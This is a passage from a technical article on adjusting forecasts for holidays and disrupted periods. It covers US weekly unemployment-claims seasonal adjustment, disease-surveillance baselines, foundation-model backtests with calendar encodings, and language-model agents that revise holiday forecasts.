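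| Strategy | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model that adapts quickly | The timing is unknown, or the future will differ from the past | It forgets the old seasonal pattern and may chase noise |
| Add a variable for the disrupted period | The disruption has a simple shape | It assumes that the old pattern returns |
| Set the disrupted period to missing | Only forecasts for the time afterwards matter | Someone has to decide when it began and ended |
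| Replace it with an estimate of what would have happened | The software cannot handle gaps | The model takes invented values for real ones, so its intervals are too narrow |
| Give it less weight | The period still contains some useful information | Most software has no option for it |
| Average several of these forecasts | The best choice is unclear | It mixes forecasts of different things |

They tried most of these on monthly visitors to Australia and daily pedestrians in Melbourne, judging the results mainly from graphs. Two of the failures resemble problems with holidays. For the tourism series, they modelled the border reopening as a steady upward slope, but they estimated the slope from just three months of data, so the forecasts for 2022 were far off. In Melbourne, a variable for the official lockdowns worked a little better than an adaptive model, except around the first lockdown.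 People had stayed at home before it began and were slow to return, so the variable's dates were wrong even after they moved the start eight days earlier.

The forecaster usually wants to know the effect of a normal festival, which favours treating the abnormal year as missing. In a regression, adding a separate variable for that week gives the same estimates for the other coefficients. The bakery's estimate returns to 0.10, based on three years. Downweighting the abnormal year makes less sense, because a festival with the shops closed gives no information about the effect when they are open.

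A year with unusual sales can still have a normal event ratio. If sales all spring were half their normal level and the festival still raised them by 10%, that year's log ratio is valid because the expected count comes from the same spring. The forecaster should decide whether to exclude a year based on what happened, such as a cancelled festival or closed shops, before looking at the ratio. Otherwise it is easy to drop whichever year's ratio differs from the rest. The year after an abnormal one also needs attention because its comparator week is abnormal, and the forecaster may have to use a baseline from two years earlier.

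### Effects that drift

The main objection to averaging over years is that effects change, so last year's effect is a better guide than a five-year average. For example, online shopping has moved purchases between days, and the effect of Christmas on American births reversed within a few decades.

The objection is right about the direction of the error but often wrong about its size. Suppose the true effect moves by a random step each year, with standard deviation δ, and each year's log ratio has a standard deviation of s around the true effect of that year. The average of the last k years, used for next year, has variance

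s² ÷ k + δ² × (k + 1)(2k + 1) ÷ (6k)

The first term falls as years are added and the second rises. The table gives the square root.

| Noise in one year s | Yearly drift δ | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 6.1% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 3% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 2% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

The best number of years to average is roughly 1.7 × s/δ, where s is the noise in one year's estimate of the effect and δ is the effect's typical drift from year to year. When the count is noisy and the drift is slow, using only last year's data is the worst choice in the table. Even when the drift is as large as the noise, two or three years do as well as one. Very old data hurt only when the count is precise or the effect changes quickly, which is more likely for a national total than for one shop.

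Drift is also hard to recognise, because noise alone puts three numbers in rising order one time in six. The bakery's effects rise from 0.04 to 0.10 to 0.16, and extending the line gives 0.22 for the fourth year. With independent noise, a next-year forecast from a straight line fitted to three points has 2.6 times the standard error of the plain average, so a real trend would have to be steep to justify using the line.

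A model can let the effect change over time without fitting a trend. In the bsts package, *Random Walk Holiday State Model*, also by Scott, has a separate effect for each day of the holiday window, and each effect changes by a random amount from one holiday to the next. Recent years therefore count for more than older ones. The typical size of these changes has to be estimated from the same few holidays, so with five years of data the result depends heavily on the prior for that size. Pooling helps here as well, since a decline in the festival effect over five years is better evidence of drift when a hundred shops show it than when one does.

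Some apparent drift in an event's effect has a known cause, and the forecaster can correct for it. Christmas effects change with the weekday, and an Eid effect may change as the festival moves from summer into spring. If a law now allows shops to open on a holiday, the holiday was in effect a different event before the law, and the forecaster should leave out those earlier years even if few remain.

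## How official weekly statistics handle holidays

Government statisticians have corrected weekly counts for holidays for decades, in public and to a fixed timetable, so their records show which problems keep coming back. One of the most closely watched series is the number of Americans who file a new claim for unemployment benefit. State offices count the claims from Sunday to Saturday, and the Department of Labor publishes the national total the following Thursday. It gives the raw count and a seasonally adjusted count, which removes the usual effects of the season and holidays:

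adjusted count = raw count ÷ seasonal factor

The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) gives a raw count of 190,370 claims for the week ending 14 March and a seasonally adjusted count of 205,000. The seasonal factor was therefore about 0.93, so claims in that week usually run about 7% below their underlying level.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the factors once a year, in advance, so they contain a forecast. Multiplying the current adjusted count by next week's factor predicts next week's raw count, assuming that layoffs stay the same. The releases usually state the change the factors imply. For that March week, the factors implied a fall of 4.2%, but the raw count fell by 8.1%. The department does not score these implied changes as forecasts. Scoring them fairly would be difficult because the gap between the implied and actual changes combines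 errors in the factors with real changes in layoffs.

### Why monthly software fails on weeks

Agencies adjust most monthly series with standard programs such as the Census Bureau's X-13ARIMA-SEATS. These programs compare each January with other Januaries, so they need the same number of periods in every year, but a year can have 52 or 53 weeks. Evans and Doherty, in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data*, give this as the reason the BLS does not use X-13 for claims.

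Even if every year had 52 weeks, the same week number would cover different dates in different years. Weeks in this series end on a Saturday, and the first Saturday of the year can be any date from 1 to 7 January. The ninth week can therefore end on 26 February in one year and 4 March in another. A single coefficient for each week number would blur the seasonal pattern where it rises or falls steeply.

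### The regression method

*Seasonal Adjustment of Weekly Time Series with Application to Unemployment Insurance Claims*, by Cleveland and Scott, describes the method the BLS used from 2002 until early 2024. The first step is to take the logarithm of each count and subtract the previous week's logarithm, which removes most of the trend and leaves weekly growth rates to explain.

Cleveland and Scott model the seasonal pattern with 30 pairs of sine and cosine waves, which have 60 coefficients. For pair j, the variables are sin(2πij/365) and cos(2πij/365), where i is the day of the year on which the week ends, so the seasonal value depends on the date, not the week number. The shortest wave lasts about 12 days. The unexplained variation (the residual sum of squares) fell from 3,020 with six pairs to 1,204 with 18 and 773 with 30, and each addition was statistically significant.

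Official weekly claims statistics use separate variables for holidays. When claimants had to file at an office, every government holiday removed a filing day. New Year's Day usually affects the second week's claims, but when it falls on a Sunday, its effect is split between the first two weeks. Independence Day on a Wednesday and some patterns of Christmas dates also have special variables.

Thanksgiving shows why the holiday and the date both matter. Few people file on the Thursday and Friday, and many who would have filed then file the next week. The table gives the seasonal factor for the week after Thanksgiving divided by the factor for Thanksgiving week.

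| Thanksgiving week ends on | Years | Ratio of the two factors |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | 2001 | 1.44 |
| 25 November | 1995, 2000 | 1.43, 1.45 |
| 26 November | 1994 | 1.42 |
| 27 November | 1993, 1999 | 1.40, 1.41 |
| 28 November | 1998 | 1.36 |
| 29 November | 1997 | 1.31 |
| 30 November | 1996, 2002 | 1.26, 1.28 |

Matching Thanksgiving weeks across years is therefore not quite enough for this count. A forecaster who applied the ten-year average of 1.38 after a Thanksgiving week ending on 30 November would forecast about 8% too many claims for the following week.

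Cleveland and Scott marked eight weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as outliers, to keep the extra layoffs out of the normal autumn pattern.

The last step lets the seasonal pattern change over time. The method estimates the wave coefficients for each year and then averages them, giving nearby years more weight. The weights depend mainly on ν, the ratio of the noise variance in a year's seasonal estimate to the variance of the real changes from year to year. The table shows the weights used to compute the seasonal factors for the latest year of a nine-year series.

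| Year of data | Weight if ν = 10 | Weight if ν = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year | 38.4% | 28.5% |
| One year earlier | 27.1% | 22.6% |
| Two years earlier | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Three years earlier | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| All before that | 8.0% | 20.7% |

The data behind these factors are on average 1.25 years older than the latest year if ν is 10 and 2 years older if ν is 24. The gap is a year longer for factors projected for the next year. A lower ν lets the factors follow changes in the season faster but also makes them noisier, and averaging fewer years of an event has the same trade-off. Cleveland and Scott used a ν of 16 for claims.

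The program lets the seasonal pattern change over time, but not the holiday effects. According to a 2021 review by Evans and colleagues, its first step is to estimate the holiday and outlier effects with a single unweighted regression over all years, so data from Labor Day 1995 count as much as data from last year's Labor Day.

### The change of 2002 and the yearly projection

The earlier method for adjusting weekly unemployment claims gave every year equal weight, so it assumed that the season and the holidays affected claims the same way each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims* reports that users complained about volatile adjusted figures at the most seasonal times of year. Cleveland and Scott found a false rise and fall in the middle of 2000, 2001 and 2002, partly because carmakers had changed the timing of their annual switch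 to new models while the fixed factors still corrected for the old summer shutdowns. On 11 April 2002, the Department of Labor began using moving seasonality, which lets the factors change from year to year.

Cleveland and Scott measured the improvement by how smooth the adjusted series became. For data ending in 2001, the typical week-to-week change fell by 17% and the typical four-week change by 18%. Smoothness is an imperfect measure because a method can also smooth a series by treating real changes in layoffs as seasonal. The gain was smaller for the year after the data ended, which projected factors have to cover, and new data caused larger revisions than under the old method. The evidence therefore supports using moving seasonality more strongly for describing past years than for forecasting the next one.

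Each year the BLS estimates the model on data through January and projects the factors for the year ahead. Before 2002 the data ended in December, in the middle of the holidays. At each annual estimation, the BLS adds the new data and revises the last five years of adjusted figures. Each year's figures therefore change up to five times, and Evans and Doherty report that the first revision is generally much larger than the last.

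### The pandemic and the switch to additive factors

Before 2020 the factors were multiplicative, as in the formula above. Suppose claims are 20% below their underlying level in an ordinary summer week and 25% above it in an ordinary winter week. The table compares dividing by factors of 0.8 and 1.25 with adding or subtracting a fixed 50,000.

| Invented week | Raw count | Multiplicative adjustment | Additive adjustment |
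|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Ordinary winter | 250,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Crisis summer | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Crisis winter | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 950,000 |

The two methods agree in ordinary years. In the crisis, the multiplicative method adds 250,000 claims in summer and would show a 36% fall by winter with no change in the raw count. The additive method is more plausible here because a factory that closes for two weeks each summer lays off about the same number of people whether or not there is a pandemic.

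The actual claims series showed the same pattern as the crisis rows. Axios (2020) reported that by late spring 2020, seasonally adjusted claims exceeded raw claims by more than 300,000 in some weeks. Many outlets reported that claims rose in the week ending 18 July for the first time in 15 weeks, but the raw count had fallen from 1.5 million to 1.4 million. The adjusted count rose because the seasonal factors implied a larger fall.

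Lou Brien, a strategist at the trading firm DRW, calculated that the adjusted average over three weeks in August 2020 was 21% above the raw average, according to Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data*. The gap had been 21.5% a year earlier, so the percentage was normal but the number of claims it added was not. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) gives a raw count of 821,591 and an adjusted count of 1,006,000 for the week ending 22 August. The adjustment added 184,000 claims, compared with 38,000 in the same week of 2019. If the seasonal shortfall was the same size in both years, the adjusted count should have been about 860,000, and the published figure was about 17% too high.

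Monthly statistics had the same problem. Monsell (2021), in *Time Series Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic at BLS*, simulated a sudden rise of 20 million in US unemployment. Multiplicative adjustment then changed the figures by 1 to 2 million, compared with a median change of 400,000 over the previous ten years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) switched its main monthly unemployment figures to additive seasonal factors without waiting for its year-end review, according to the bureau's *The Challenges of Seasonal Adjustment during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The switch took longer for weekly unemployment claims. The Labor Department was already using factors projected for the whole year, and Monsell explains that the BLS had to rewrite its weekly program before it could produce additive ones. The new model also needed a separate outlier term for every week of the pandemic. Erica Groshen,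 a former head of the BLS, blamed the arrangement in which an administrative agency publishes an economic indicator without its own statisticians to maintain it.

The Department of Labor published the first additive figure on 3 September 2020. Adjusted claims fell by 130,000, from 1,011,000 to 881,000, but the raw count in the same release rose by 7,591. The department had not recalculated the earlier weeks, and Calculated Risk's *Technical Note on Weekly Unemployment* (2020) had passed on a warning to expect an artificial drop. Haver Analytics' *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* (2020) calculated that claims had risen to 883,000 on a consistent method, so the whole reported fall came from the change of formula.

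The BLS has since returned to multiplicative factors but keeps the additive factors for the weeks ending 21 March 2020 to 19 June 2021, and it will not revise them again. The adjusted claims published in the summer of 2020 differ from those in the current series, which matters when using adjusted claims to backtest a forecasting method across this period.

### The present method and two Thanksgivings

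Since March 2024 the BLS has used a structural time series model, which splits the weekly count into a trend, a seasonal pattern, holiday effects, outliers and noise. The trend and seasonal pattern can drift by a random amount each week, at a rate estimated from the data. A Kalman filter, which updates each part as a new count arrives, estimates the model and projects the seasonal factors. Once a year, the BLS makes a second pass backward through the data to improve the estimates for past weeks.

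Some holiday patterns are too rare for any model to estimate well. Evans and Doherty mention that a late Thanksgiving or a Christmas on a Friday may need its own variable, and that such patterns recur only every 5, 6 or 11 years. Christmas falls on a Friday in 2026. It last did so in 2020, during the pandemic, and before that in 2015 and 2009. A holiday's effect can also change between occurrences. They note that claimants in every state can now file online, so a closed office no longer stops them, although family events and travel may still delay some claims.

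The choice of model matters little in ordinary years. Evans and colleagues compared the old program, a structural model and the fractional airline model on claims from 2009 to 2019, and the adjusted series were hard to tell apart. Because a year averages 52.18 weeks, the fractional airline model combines 82% of the value from 52 weeks earlier with 18% of the value from 53 weeks earlier. Forecasters can copy this blend and also use it as a good comparator for an ordinary week, but near a holiday it would mix a holiday week with a normal one, so they have to remove the holiday effects first.

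Thanksgiving 2025 was a hard test of the projected factors. The raw count fell by 49,419 to 197,221, as SJV Sun's *Jobless claims plunge to lowest level in three years* reported. The adjusted count came to 191,000, when economists had expected 220,000. The next week it jumped by 44,000, the change that Reuters' *Weekly Jobless Claims Surge on Seasonal Data Adjustments* (2025) put down mainly to difficulties with the holiday adjustment. According to CME Group, the factors implied a 28.7% rise in the raw count after Thanksgiving, and it rose by 58.0%. The BLS re-estimated the factors in March 2026, with these results:

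| Week ending | Adjusted claims as reported in December 2025 | After the March 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | 218,000 | 218,000 |
| 29 November 2025 (Thanksgiving) | 191,000 | 216,000 |
| 6 December 2025 | 236,000 | 235,000 |

After the revision, the three-year low disappeared and the jump shrank from 44,000 to 19,000. The revised factors imply a rise of about 45% in the raw count after Thanksgiving (1.58 ÷ 1.09). A forecaster using the projected rise of 28.7% would have predicted about 255,000 raw claims for the week after the holiday, 19% below the actual 313,000.

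The new factors could still be wrong. The BLS estimated them partly from the 2025 counts, so the model may have treated some real change in layoffs as part of the holiday. An adjusted count has no true value to check it against, so nobody can say how much of the 58% was seasonal. The series is good evidence that holiday weeks repeatedly cause large errors, even for specialists with decades of data. It can't be used to test whether a holiday adjustment improves forecasts, because the department has never published forecasts with and without one side by side.

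The same dispute returned in 2026. Adjusted claims rose in Memorial Day week to their highest level since February, though volatility around the holiday may have contributed (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Jobless Claims Rose in May Holiday Week to Most Since February*). In Thanksgiving week they fell to 181,000, the fewest since May 1969 (Brown, 2026, *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low*). Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the bank Jefferies, called the number "good, but difficult to trust" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Jobless Claims Fall to 181,000, Lowest Since May 1969*). A revision as large as the previous year's would raise it to 206,000, no longer the lowest since 1969. The revision may well be smaller, since the 2026 factors already take account of the 2025 holiday. Evans and Doherty also cite research showing that most weekly changes in adjusted claims are not statistically significant,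 even before allowing for the difficulty of adjusting for a holiday.

### Expected counts in disease surveillance

Public health agencies compare each week's reports of an infection with a count expected from the same weeks of past years, and investigate when the reports are unusually high. The statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published the best-known method in 1996, for laboratory reports in England and Wales. Many agencies now use versions of it to check hundreds of infections automatically each week.

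For the current week, the method takes the same week of each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side, which gives 35 counts. It fits a regression with a time trend to these counts, allowing for overdispersion. It then reduces the weight of weeks with unusually high counts, which may have been outbreaks, and fits the regression again. The result is an expected count and an upper limit. Leaving out the trend and some refinements, the limit is roughly

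expected count + 2.58 × √(φ × expected count)

where φ measures the scatter of the past counts relative to the Poisson model and is never less than 1. Reports above the limit trigger an alert.

Suppose an infection has 100 reports in every ordinary week. Laboratories close around Christmas, so reports fall to 60 in Christmas week, recover to 80 in New Year week, and rise to 120 the week after as the backlog arrives. The table shows how the baseline changes when these weeks fall within the seven-week window every year, and how it changes when a past outbreak doubles the count for three weeks in one of the five years.

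| Past counts in the window | Expected, equal weights | Upper limit | Expected, after reducing weights | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks only | 100 | 126 | 100 | 126 |
| Christmas weeks in every year | 94 | 140 | 92 | 136 |
| Three outbreak weeks in one year | 109 | 182 | 101 | 128 |

The past outbreak hardly changes the expected count, but it raises the limit from 126 to 182 because it increases the scatter. Reducing the weights of the high counts removes nearly all of this effect. The method helps little with Christmas because it reduces the weight only of high counts. The low holiday weeks keep their full weight and the busy week after them loses some, so the expected count moves further from 100.

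An outbreak with 130 reports in the third week of January would trigger an alert if the past weeks used for comparison were all ordinary, but not if they included Christmas. In Christmas week, reports could double from 60 to 120 without triggering an alert. A variable for the holiday weeks would help with both problems if there are enough reports to estimate it.

A seven-week window only partly corrects for moving holidays. Easter fell in week 14 of 2026 and between weeks 13 and 16 in the previous five years, so a window centered on week 14 includes all of those Easters. But each Easter week is one of seven weeks used from its year. If Easter closures cut that week's reports by 14%, the expected count falls by only 2%, so the limit for Easter week is still too high.

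Farrington and colleagues revised the method in 2013, mainly because it raised too many false alarms. The original rule reduced the weight of any week more than one standard deviation above its expected count. This affected many ordinary weeks and made the limit too low, so the revision raised the cut-off to 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the outbreak weeks would still lose most of their weight, and the post-Christmas backlog would keep all of its weight.

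Neither version corrects for abnormally low counts in past weeks. Influenza almost vanished in the winter of 2020–21, and the five-year baseline for January 2026 includes January 2021. If that year had 20 reports a week and the other four had 100, the average would be 84, and an ordinary January would look 19% above normal. A trend fitted to the same data would rise steeply and overshoot. For this reason, the original method drops the trend when it predicts more than any past count in the window. The analyst has to exclude the low year by hand, as with any festival held under lockdown.

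## Backtests of forecasts with and without event information

Researchers can use a backtest to find out whether a holiday adjustment improves a forecast, which they cannot tell from the claims figures. They run the same method twice over the same past period, once with event information and once without, and score holidays and ordinary days separately.

In 2018 Florian Ziel compared forecasts of German electricity load with and without holiday information, using 31 ways of coding public holidays. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* that modelling the holidays cut forecast error by more than 80% on holidays and by about 10% on ordinary days. Finer groupings of holidays did not consistently help.

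The gain on ordinary days can arise because load models often start from recent values, such as the load at the same hour a week earlier. A holiday that the model ignores can therefore also worsen the forecast for the week after. The same problem occurs in weekly forecasts when the comparator week contains a festival.

### Four foundation models on nine hourly series

In 2026, Kreusel's team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran a much broader trial with four time-series foundation models (Chronos-2, TabPFN-TS-3, TiRex-2 and Google's TimesFM-3). These models are trained in advance on many series and forecast a new one without further training. The trial used nine hourly series, covering road traffic in Madrid, subway and bus passengers in New York, bicycle hire in Washington, household water use in Alicante and German electricity load (four series).

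At each midnight of a series' test year, each model forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 8,192 hours, or about 49 weeks. The researchers ran each model without calendar information, and then with each of seven encodings, which turn the hour, the weekday and the holiday into numbers that the model can use. They scored the forecasts by MASE, which scales the error by that of a seasonal naive forecast, here one that repeats the value from the same hour of the previous week.

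The table shows the average MASE over the nine series. "As Sundays" is an encoding that treats every public holiday as a Sunday.

| Method | Holidays, no calendar information | Holidays, as Sundays | Ordinary days, no calendar information | Ordinary days, as Sundays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive (last week's value) | 2.94 | | 0.97 | |
| Average of past days of the same kind | | 1.54 | | 1.09 |
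| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.25 | 0.635 | 0.622 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.16 | 0.773 | 0.679 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 1.23 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.602 | 0.613 |

Without calendar information, the foundation models are far better than the seasonal naive forecast on ordinary days but only a little better on holidays. TimesFM-3's error is 3.5 times as large on holidays as on ordinary days. Treating holidays as Sundays cuts the holiday error by 43% to 59%, depending on the model.

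The method in the second row is the most useful for a forecaster with a spreadsheet. It forecasts each hour of a holiday as the average of that hour on past Sundays and holidays. On holidays, it beats all four foundation models, which have between 58 and 330 million parameters, when they have no calendar information. On ordinary days, it does worse than repeating last week's values, because an average over 49 weeks adjusts too slowly to changes in the level and the season.

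The naive forecast also gives a rough check on Ziel's 10%. The averages imply that holidays make up about 3.5% of days, or 13 a year. A forecast that repeats last week misses on the holiday and again a week later, when it copies the holiday's value to a normal day. If the second miss is as large as the first, the MASE is about 0.89 on the other ordinary days, compared with 0.97 on all ordinary days. Ignoring holidays would then account for about 8% of the error on ordinary days.

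Holidays affect some series much more than others. On holidays, the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 4.4 for subway passengers and 3.9 for Madrid traffic, but only 1.9 for bicycle hire and 1.5 for water use. Holidays affect water use less because people still wash and cook when they don't commute.

### What the model receives about a holiday

The simplest encoding of a holiday is a flag equal to 1 on holidays and 0 otherwise. With a flag, the model has to estimate from the history whether a holiday raises or lowers the count, and by how much. Target encoding instead gives the model the average past count for days of the same kind. The researchers recalculated these averages from the history before each forecast, so they included no future data.

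Suppose a bus route carried these numbers of passengers between 8 and 9 am in the recent past:

- ordinary Mondays: 500, 520 and 540
- Sundays: 90, 100 and 110
- holidays: 120 on a Monday and 180 on a Thursday

Next Monday is a holiday. If holidays count as Sundays, the encoding for 8 am is 120, the average of the five Sunday and holiday values. If holidays form an eighth weekday, it is 150, the average of the two holiday values. If the encoding separates holidays by weekday, it is 120, the value from the only past holiday that fell on a Monday. A fourth version gives the model both the average for all Mondays (420, including the holiday) and the average for all holidays (150), and the model learns how to weight them.

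These choices involve the same trade-off as shrinkage. Pooling holidays with Sundays uses many observations but assumes that the two are alike. A separate average for Monday holidays avoids that assumption but uses only one or two observations. The table gives the average MASE on holidays for every encoding in the trial.

| What the model receives | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS-3 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
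|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calendar information | 2.23 | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.12 |
| Flag, with hour and weekday as numbers | 1.56 | 1.30 | 2.08 | 1.38 |
| Flag, with hour and weekday as waves | 1.63 | 1.23 | 2.22 | 1.31 |
| Flag, with a yes/no column for each hour and weekday | 2.02 | 1.37 | 2.26 | 1.55 |
| Average, holidays as Sundays | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Average, holidays as an eighth weekday | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
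| Average, holidays separate for each weekday | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Two averages, by weekday and by holiday | 1.23 | 1.36 | 2.10 | 1.03 |

Only two of the 28 combinations, both TiRex-2 with a flag, score worse than no calendar information. Separating holidays by weekday is worse than pooling them for every model, which agrees with Ziel's finding about finer groups. The difference widens with a shorter history of 2,048 hours, about 12 weeks, which contains 12 Sundays but only about three holidays. With this history, TabPFN-TS-3 scores 1.26 when holidays are treated as Sundays but 2.58 when they are separated by weekday, hardly better than its 2.61 without calendar information.

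The same information can improve one model's forecasts and worsen another's. Giving TiRex-2 two averages barely improves its holiday forecasts. On one Madrid holiday, its response to the weekday average nearly cancelled its response to the holiday average, and the forecast was too high. For the New York subway, its holiday forecasts were worse with each of the four kinds of average than with no calendar information.

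A separate test shows how much of this comes from the models. The researchers gave each model the true future values as an input, so a model that used them perfectly would have had no error. TimesFM-3 came close, with a MASE of 0.08, but Chronos-2 had 0.30 overall and 0.55 on holidays. Better event information therefore can't remove all of a model's holiday error. Multiplying a baseline by an event effect avoids this problem because the whole effect reaches the forecast.

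### The cost on ordinary days

Calendar information made the forecasts for ordinary days worse in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and encoding. Six of the 12 involve TimesFM-3, the most accurate of the four models without calendar information. This is probably because TimesFM-3 already picks up the daily and weekly pattern from the history, so a year-long average for the same hour and weekday mostly adds stale information. All seven encodings contain the hour and weekday as well as the holiday, so the loss cannot be attributed to the holiday information alone.

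The losses on ordinary days are small, but they affect many more days than the gains on holidays. Holidays make up 3.5% of days, so an increase of 0.01 in the ordinary-day error cancels a fall of about 0.28 in the holiday error. For TimesFM-3 with holidays treated as Sundays, the lower error on holidays takes 0.039 off the yearly average, and the higher error on ordinary days adds back 0.011. The average falls from 0.654 to 0.628, or by 4%.

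For subway passengers, giving TimesFM-3 the two averages nearly halved its holiday error, from 2.85 to 1.47, but raised its ordinary-day error from 0.545 to 0.642. MASE over the whole year rose from 0.634 to 0.674, so scoring only the holidays would have led to choosing a method that made the year's forecasts worse.

Because holiday dates are known in advance, a forecaster can avoid the loss by using the Sunday encoding on holidays and the plain model on all other days. The averages in the table imply that this would give TimesFM-3 a yearly MASE of about 0.616, lower than any of its seven encodings achieved.

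A trial in a single building found the same pattern with a different balance. Vasulkar, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly electricity use of a university building in Delft on 57 days in early 2024 (*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting*). They ran the same version of TimesFM from past consumption alone and then with 30 added variables, including holidays, opening hours, examination weeks and the weather.

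They measured forecast error by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight.

| Kind of day | Days in the test | RMSE from past use alone (kWh) | RMSE with 30 variables (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 11 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| Workdays | 34 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Weekends | 12 | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| All days | 57 | 32.5 | 30.3 |

The mean absolute error over all days fell only slightly, from 20.01 to 19.97 kWh. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 2.7 lower to 2.1 higher, so this test doesn't show whether the added variables help overall.

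The extra variables reduced squared error by about 1,330 per holiday and increased it by about 148 per other day. If used every day, they therefore reduce total squared error only when holidays make up more than 10% of days, or about 37 a year. The university exceeded this threshold, with holidays on about a fifth of the days in the data. With the same changes in error per day, an office with 10 public holidays a year would have lost accuracy unless it used the variables only on holidays.

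The test includes only 11 holidays, and the variables cover much more than the holiday calendar, so the gain is not a reliable measure of the value of holiday information. The weather data were measured on the day itself, so a real forecaster would not have had them. That should have favoured the version with more variables, but its workday forecasts were still worse.

The building's own history was also useful. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was trained on the previous year of the building's data with the same 30 variables. Its RMSE on holidays and weekends together was 29.5 kWh, compared with 35.6 kWh for TimesFM with the variables. On workdays its RMSE was 32.2 kWh, worse than that of TimesFM.

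### A language model that revises a holiday forecast

All the trials so far give the event information to the forecasting model. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and revise its baseline forecast afterwards, as a person does in a judgemental adjustment. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make these revisions at the travel company Trip.com.

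An earlier version of TimesFM produces the baseline forecast. The language model then looks up the holiday calendar, retrieves past sales for similar periods and edits the forecast through a few permitted operations, such as multiplying a range of dates or replacing the values for particular days. It can't change past data or the stored baseline, and it must log its evidence for each edit. It is also instructed to skip the edit if the baseline already reflects the event, to avoid counting a holiday twice.

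The researchers tested it on daily ticket sales for one popular air route within China. They forecast the 23 days from 1 February 2026, which included the Spring Festival holiday from 15 to 23 February. Over the nine holiday days, the mean absolute percentage error was 33% for the revised forecast, 156% for Prophet and 263% for TimesFM alone. Prophet had the holiday dates, but it applied a fairly uniform effect that underestimated the drop in sales. TimesFM alone kept forecasting the usual level, while actual sales fell to perhaps a third of that.

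According to the log, the improvement came when the agent replaced the forecasts for the nine days with sales from the 2025 festival, which began on 28 January. It did the same for the six days before the holiday, when sales run down. Matching days by their distance from the holiday and repeating last year's values is a seasonal naive forecast with a better comparator, which a forecaster could make in a spreadsheet.

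Liao and colleagues did not test that simple forecast, so their trial can't separate the benefit of the language model from that of matching the right days. It shows how much accuracy a forecast loses when it ignores that Lunar New Year moved from 29 January to 17 February.

A second test began on 31 December 2025 and covered 126 days, including four holidays. The next table gives the mean absolute errors in the study's rescaled units. The row for ordinary days can be calculated from the other rows.

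| Period | Days | Prophet | TimesFM | TimesFM revised by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 3 | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival | 3 | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| Ordinary days | 106 | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All days | 126 | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The agent is the most accurate on every holiday, but it gains nothing on ordinary days because it leaves the TimesFM baseline almost unchanged. Prophet's error on those days is a quarter lower, so Prophet and the agent nearly tie over the whole period. Using Prophet on ordinary days and the agent on holidays would have given an error of about 142. That combination relies on hindsight, but the result shows that the baseline and the holiday adjustment are separate sources of error, and that a good adjustment does not make up for a poor baseline over a long period.

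For New Year, the agent divided sales on 1 January 2025 by sales on the next day, a normal working day, and multiplied the baseline by the result, 0.60. For Qingming, it multiplied the baseline for 6 April by 0.65, the ratio of sales on the same date in 2025 to sales on nearby weekdays. Both ratios estimate an event effect from one year of data. For the Spring Festival, the agent in this run scaled the 2025 values by the change in the normal sales level, giving a year-over-year baseline aligned on the holiday. The percentage error was 30%, slightly better than in the first test, although the forecast began more than six weeks before the holiday instead of two.

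One year was enough because the festival cut sales on this route by half or more, far more than sales normally vary. The results come from one route and one set of holidays, and both tests cover the same Spring Festival.

The agent can also store lessons from earlier errors and use them later. Over three ordinary weeks in January 2026, using the stored lessons raised the error slightly in the second week, from 172 to 176, and lowered it in the third, from 93 to 60.

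### Adjusting sales forecasts by judgement

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) uses a language model to adjust a baseline forecast that Chronos-2 makes from past counts alone. The language model gives each outside variable, such as a promotion or the load forecast, one of five labels, from strongly downward to strongly upward, with "no effect" in the middle. It then turns the labels into a numerical adjustment.

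Once the outcome is known, the language model writes four other sets of labels that might have fit the case. The system turns all five sets into adjustments and keeps the one closest to the outcome, if it beats the unadjusted baseline. These stored cases guide later adjustments.

JudgeCast had the lowest errors on each of the seven main datasets. On average, its absolute error was 6.5% lower than the strongest competitor's. Five of the datasets are hourly electricity prices and one is Austrian electricity load, none of which is a count. The seventh is daily sales at ten Rossmann shops, with calendar and promotion variables. On that dataset, JudgeCast's adjustments reduced Chronos-2's mean absolute error from 1,311 to 1,197, or by 9%.

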